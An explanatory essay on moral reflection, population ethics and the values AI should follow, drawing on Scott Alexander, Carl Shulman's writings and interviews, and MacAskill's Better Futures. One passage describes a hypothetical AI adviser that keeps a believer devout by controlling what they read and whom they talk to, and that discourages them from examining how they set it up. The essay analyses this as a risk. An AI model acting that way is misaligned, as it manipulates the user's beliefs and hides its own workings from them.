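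Alexander says that dealing with such arguments feels like a mugging. He proposes a rule that it is bad to create people whose lives are worse than nothing, and neutral or slightly bad to create people whose lives are good but below average. This rule blocks the move from World A to World B. Alexander would switch axioms if MacAskill proved that the rule also required him to let seagulls peck out his eyes. If every set of axioms led to something terrible, he writes, "I will just refuse to extend things to infinity." He admits this is "anti-intellectual".

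Switching axioms to save a firm judgment is ordinary reflective equilibrium. Refusing to extend them is more radical but can still be consistent, because a principle that covers only familiar cases doesn't contradict a judgment about an unfamiliar one. In this respect Alexander's later position is easier to defend than his earlier one, although he doesn't say where the familiar cases end.

He also imagines a friendly AI offering him twenty-eight changes to the world, each obviously better than the one before, but with the last he loses his eyes. He would refuse the first change, which protects him just as refusing bets protects someone with impossible probabilities. He accepts that this probably means giving up a real improvement. But he knows to refuse only because he has asked the AI where the series ends. Plenty of obvious improvements lead to nothing worse, and someone who couldn't see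 the rest of the series couldn't tell from the first step whether to take it.

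## What has Carl Shulman said about moral reflection and the values AI should follow?

*Tendencies in reflective equilibrium* doesn't mention AI. The subject came up only in the comment that criticized CEV for its starting point. The commenter compared CEV with CFAI, an older proposal of Yudkowsky's, which, as the commenter read it, would also have evaluated the process that gave people their values.

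In the thread, Shulman wrote about Pascal's mugging. But he had coauthored a paper on machine ethics two years earlier, and he later returned to the question of whether people should trust the processes that shaped their values.

### Free variables

In *Which consequentialism?* (2009), Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton responded to researchers who wanted to build moral machines around consequentialism, the family of theories on which the right action is the one with the best results. The best-known example is utilitarianism, which measures results by welfare. The three-page paper lists some of the versions of consequentialism that philosophers have proposed and discusses their "free variables", the choices that the basic theory leaves open and about which people's intuitions conflict.

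pedrochaves and Kaj_Sotala, in *Moral Divergence*, a wiki summary of the paper, describe several of these settings. For example, utilitarians who care about satisfying preferences disagree about whether a preference must actually come true or whether the person only has to experience it as satisfied. Suppose a novelist wants her book to outlive her, and it goes out of print the day after she dies. On one version she has lost something, and on the other she hasn't.

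Utilitarians also disagree about whether to add up people's welfare or average it. Ten people with a welfare of 8 each have a total of 80, and twenty people with a welfare of 5 each have a total of 100, so adding favors the larger group and averaging favors the smaller one. The difference seldom matters to a charity that treats a painful disease, because treatment raises both the total and the average, but it would matter a great deal to a machine that could decide how many people will exist.

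According to pedrochaves and Kaj_Sotala, the paper argues that machines with different consequentialist theories may not behave similarly, even though consequentialists mostly recommend similar actions today. The argument is based on how people make moral decisions. Much of the research suggests that people rely mostly on unconscious intuitions and supply the reasons afterwards. Two utilitarians might both refuse to frame an innocent man because the idea horrifies them, even if their theories would sometimes recommend it. A machine that had only the written theory wouldn't feel that horror.

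Most work on machine ethics assumed that designers would gradually improve machines less capable than themselves and could correct them along the way. In a companion paper, *Machine ethics and superintelligence* (2009), Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton point out that this assumption makes the problem much simpler and need not hold for machines with human-level or greater abilities.

The three authors didn't want designers to write a moral theory into a machine by hand, because philosophers seem unlikely to agree on one by arguing. They were also wary of having the machine learn morality from examples, since it might generalize badly. If every lie in its examples upset somebody, it might treat a lie nobody discovers as harmless. They recommended drawing on moral psychology, neuroscience and experimental philosophy, which studies people's intuitions with surveys and experiments. Even if this research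 produced a good theory of how people reach their moral judgments, it would leave open which of those judgments a machine should adopt.

### Tracing an intuition to its source

Shulman discussed that problem, for people rather than machines, in a 2016 conversation with Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that was investigating which kinds of beings deserve moral concern. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Carl Shulman, August 19, 2016* (2016) is a summary, not a transcript, so the wording is mostly not his. He suggested identifying the process that probably produced an intuition, working out what the same process would produce in other circumstances, and then deciding whether to endorse that process as a source of moral views.

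Shulman imagined a world with booths that pay people a fixed sum, cause them pain, and then erase both the memory of the pain and any conditioning from it. If a booth erased only the memory, its users would probably still learn to avoid it. With both erased, users are left with only the money. He expected that people in this world would come to approve of using the booths and would develop theories on which at least some unremembered experiences don't matter morally.

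They would probably arrive at those theories whether or not the pain mattered, because nothing in the booth can affect what they learn. This is a good reason to discount their confidence, though it doesn't prove them wrong. Shulman gave no verdict on the booths, but he gave one on a similar case. He thought people naturally assign no moral importance to mental processes they aren't conscious of, such as those in the gut's nervous system or the non-dominant half of the brain. On reflection, he didn't endorse ignoring these processes just because they are hidden from the part of the mind that makes decisions.

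Alexander's Bob could use the same method on his two prison sentences. If he found that he gave longer sentences when he was hungry, he could reject hunger as an influence on his verdicts before he had any view about the correct sentence. This is better than asking himself which answer he prefers, but he would still have to supply his own standard for judging the process.

He could also take the method too far, because most values look a little suspicious once you know where they came from. Shulman thought that many things philosophers list as good in themselves began as means to something else. Virtues, for example, may have become valued partly because they made people useful to their own communities and dangerous to outsiders. He considered values learned by imitation, such as taboos, especially open to random influences. But he allowed that a person might endorse many of these values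 after learning their history. For instance, someone who learns that friendship helped their ancestors survive may still want friends just as much.

Shulman also found it useful to imagine that a strange situation was common and ask what he would think then. One such situation is a machine that destroys your body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, which raises the question of whether you would survive. He used this technique because people normally reach sensible views with a lot of help from others, and nobody has experience with such a machine. He suspected that anyone who faced such copying regularly would come under pressure to change their intuitions about identity.

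This works less well for the booths. They are common in the imagined world, but people there approve of them only because the booths prevent anyone from learning what is wrong with them. Imagining that a practice is widespread can correct for its unfamiliarity, but it can also lead us to adopt the mistakes that a society with that practice would make. Shulman's gambling example has a similar weakness. People tend to refuse reasonable risks, and he suggested that seeing others win makes them bolder, partly because they imitate winners. But people also see others win lotteries, and imitating those winners is expensive.

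Muehlhauser had considered a more ambitious exercise, forecasting what a large population of copies of himself would advise if they had learned many facts, heard many arguments and lived very different lives. Shulman expected this to have some value, but nobody can check the forecast because the copies don't exist. He suggested also making predictions that can be checked, such as what you will think about a moral question in a month or what an opinion survey will find.

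Suppose Muehlhauser made fifty predictions about his own future views, each with 80% confidence. If about forty came true, he would have some evidence that he could predict the effects of further thought. If only twenty-five did, he should be much less confident in his predictions about the copies. Even forty correct predictions would be limited evidence, because a month of ordinary life is unlikely to change a person as much as a different upbringing would. The copies might also disagree, and then he would have to decide how to combine their advice.

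There is also a limit to how different the copies can be. Shulman warned that if you change the factors behind your intuitions radically enough, none of your existing values will survive, and in some cases you will have no values left, since most possible minds have no coherent moral values. You therefore have to choose which changes are reasonable, and your present values will presumably influence that choice, so the method can't be a completely independent check on them. Shulman also thought that experimental philosophy, one of the fields the 2009 paper recommended, had produced some helpful research, but that some of its research was unreliable and would probably fail to replicate.

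### AI advisers and locked-in values

By 2024 Shulman was considering what would happen if people had AI systems to help them reflect. In the second part of an interview with him on the 80,000 Hours podcast, host Rob Wiblin asked whether people might use AI advisers to make their views more extreme or to protect those views from further thought.

Shulman thought the evidence was mixed. Few people would pay for a service that openly promised to lie to them, and the Soviet Communist Party called its newspaper *Pravda*, which means "truth". But people also like news that flatters their side. He imagined someone who is certain that their religion or politics is correct and notices that honest AI systems tend to weaken people's commitment to it. This person might ask an AI to help them remain a good believer. The AI could then manage what they read and whom they talk to, and might early on stop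 them from thinking about how they had set it up. Later technology might let people alter their emotions directly and make a commitment permanent.

This believer is a difficult case for any account that relies on endorsement. They approve of both their faith and the arrangement that protects it, and they currently have no internal conflict. By Alexander's definition, they may have reached reflective equilibrium. Shulman's 2016 method gives a reason for doubt, because an AI that only strengthens a belief would do so whether or not the belief was true. But the believer has to be willing to use the method, and the AI's role is to keep them unwilling.

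AI could also make false views easier to defend. Young Earth creationists can find very few scientists to speak for them, but with AI they could produce as much polished material as they liked. The danger is greater when a government controls the AI advisers. Shulman thought that if Iran's ruling clerics saw that some AI systems undermined faith and others strengthened it, they might collectively choose the second kind, use it on themselves too, and become steadily more extreme as they competed to seem loyal.

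Still, his best guess was that these technologies would improve people's understanding enormously and lead to broad agreement on empirical truth wherever there is such truth. That prediction doesn't cover values. People who agreed about everything an animal feels could still disagree about how much its feelings matter.

However, he seems to expect better knowledge to change how people treat animals. In an EA Forum comment, Shulman sketched a future in which superintelligent advisers lead to a worldwide ban on farming miserable animals, or on all animal farming. In that future, people also become much richer and meat substitutes become cheap, so it would be hard to tell how much of the change came from moral reflection and how much from meat becoming easy to give up. He has also said that he doesn't prioritize working out how much different minds matter, because he thinks the most important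 decisions that depend on the answer will come when AI has helped philosophy and the sciences of mind mature.

### Utilitarianism with absolute power

Leaving the hard questions until later works only if nobody settles them by force first. In another comment, Shulman argued that most people have reason to oppose any form of utilitarianism holding absolute power. Ordinary morality ranks outcomes, but it also includes ways of living with people who rank them differently, such as tolerance between rival ideologies in a liberal society. Most forms of utilitarianism leave these out. A utilitarian ruler who cared only about pleasure might take everything that living things need to survive and use it to produce as much pleasure as possible in some other form. One who cared mainly about preventing suffering might want to get rid of every creature that could suffer.

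Shulman's other example is a ruler who keeps playing double or nothing with the universe. If each round has a 51% chance of doubling the value of everything and a 49% chance of destroying it, each round raises the expected value by 2%, so a ruler who simply maximizes expected value always plays again. After ten rounds the expected value is about 22% higher, but the chance that anything still exists is only about 1 in 840. If the ruler never stops, destruction is certain. The ruler would eventually stop if there were a limit to how good an outcome could be, but that wouldn't remove the other dangers.

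Shulman also objected to theories that count only pleasure and pain. He would rather keep his memories, knowledge and autonomy than have someone force pleasure drugs on him. Someone following such a theory might override this wish for his own good, because the theory doesn't count it. He was concerned about AI systems for the same reason. Many may care mainly about things in the outside world, and he thought it would be bad to ignore those concerns just because they aren't about the AI's own experiences.

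Shulman's argument depends on what people want to protect, and few want to lose everything they have to somebody else's theory. A convinced utilitarian could use Shulman's own method from 2016 to object that perhaps people tolerate other ideologies because tolerant societies avoided civil wars, and that perhaps, on reflection, they shouldn't endorse that origin. But the argument doesn't depend on tolerance being good in itself. Shulman added that many utilitarians would themselves do better to replace their theory with something less frightening, because other people would then have less reason to fight it.

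His suggestions for governing powerful AI also rely on agreement between people with different views. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed AI systems that might serve as soldiers or police and have to decide whom to obey in a constitutional crisis. He wanted rival groups to inspect these systems jointly, explore how different principles would work in practice, and approve the systems' motivations, preferably by a large supermajority. He called this a much more demanding version of Anthropic's constitutional AI, in which the company gives its chatbot written principles to follow.

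Under this arrangement, the AI would follow rules that existing groups can accept. Unlike CEV, this doesn't require anyone to work out what humanity would want after ideal reflection. But a supermajority can agree on a mistake, and if changing the rules also takes a supermajority, a minority can then block the correction.

### Would reflection lead people to the same values?

MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) is a series of essays about making the future better, rather than ensuring that humanity survives. One of its arguments is that value may be fragile, because if the value of the future is the product of many factors, getting any one of them badly wrong loses most of it. Shulman argued in a comment that fixing one factor would then gain very little. Suppose there are ten factors and society will get each of them only a tenth right. The future will then have 10⁻¹⁰ of its greatest possible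 value. Fixing one factor completely would make the future ten times better, but it would still have only 10⁻⁹ of that value.

Suppose instead that value isn't fragile, because better knowledge, greater wealth and improved bargaining reliably lead people to the right answers. The future would then go very well unless something prevents that, such as a permanent dictatorship with bizarre aims. A one in a million chance of preventing that dictatorship would be worth about 10⁻⁶ of the best possible future, over 1,000 times as much as fixing the factor. Even someone who thought this view only 1% likely to be true would do about eleven times better, in expectation, by working to prevent the dictatorship.

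MacAskill replied that the argument depends on the number of factors. It works with a hundred, but with only five, society might get four right without help and need someone to fix the last. He also thought the argument fails if a good future is easy to reach because there is a low limit on how good any future can be. A future that reaches 100% of a low limit isn't obviously better than one that reaches 1% of a much higher limit.

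Shulman's argument is about where effort would do the most good, and it doesn't show that people's values will converge. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, another essay in the series, makes a similar argument for concentrating on worlds with broad convergence, but also explains why we may not be in one. People have done very little moral reflection so far, and their views could move much further apart as they do more. Similarly, two people who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten meters, but far apart after a hundred miles.

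Much of today's agreement is also about things that are useful for almost any purpose. People who think welfare consists of pleasure and people who think it consists of getting what you want can both support better health care. With far more advanced technology, the first group might aim for a uniform bliss in which nobody has many preferences left to satisfy. Shulman and his coauthors had much the same worry about moral machines in 2009, and Forethought even writes of "free parameters" in ethics. Two utilitarians who agreed that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Forethought sees little reason to expect them to agree if there are no independent moral facts. They might also disagree about how to reflect, since one might give more weight to a simple theory and the other to their original intuitions.

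If there are independent moral facts, people might discover them and not care. Forethought suspects that many people would regard an ideally reflective version of themselves as an unwelcome stranger and ignore its advice. It also doesn't expect greater wealth to help much. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of those earnings. This is weak evidence about a society millions of times richer, but it doesn't suggest that people become generous as soon as they can afford to.

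Bargaining looks more promising, because it can work without convergence. Suppose most people want a comfortable and fairly familiar human society, while a small group wants as much welfare as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the small group every other galaxy within reach, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. But a group can make such a deal only while it has something to bargain with, and it might have nothing under a permanent dictatorship.
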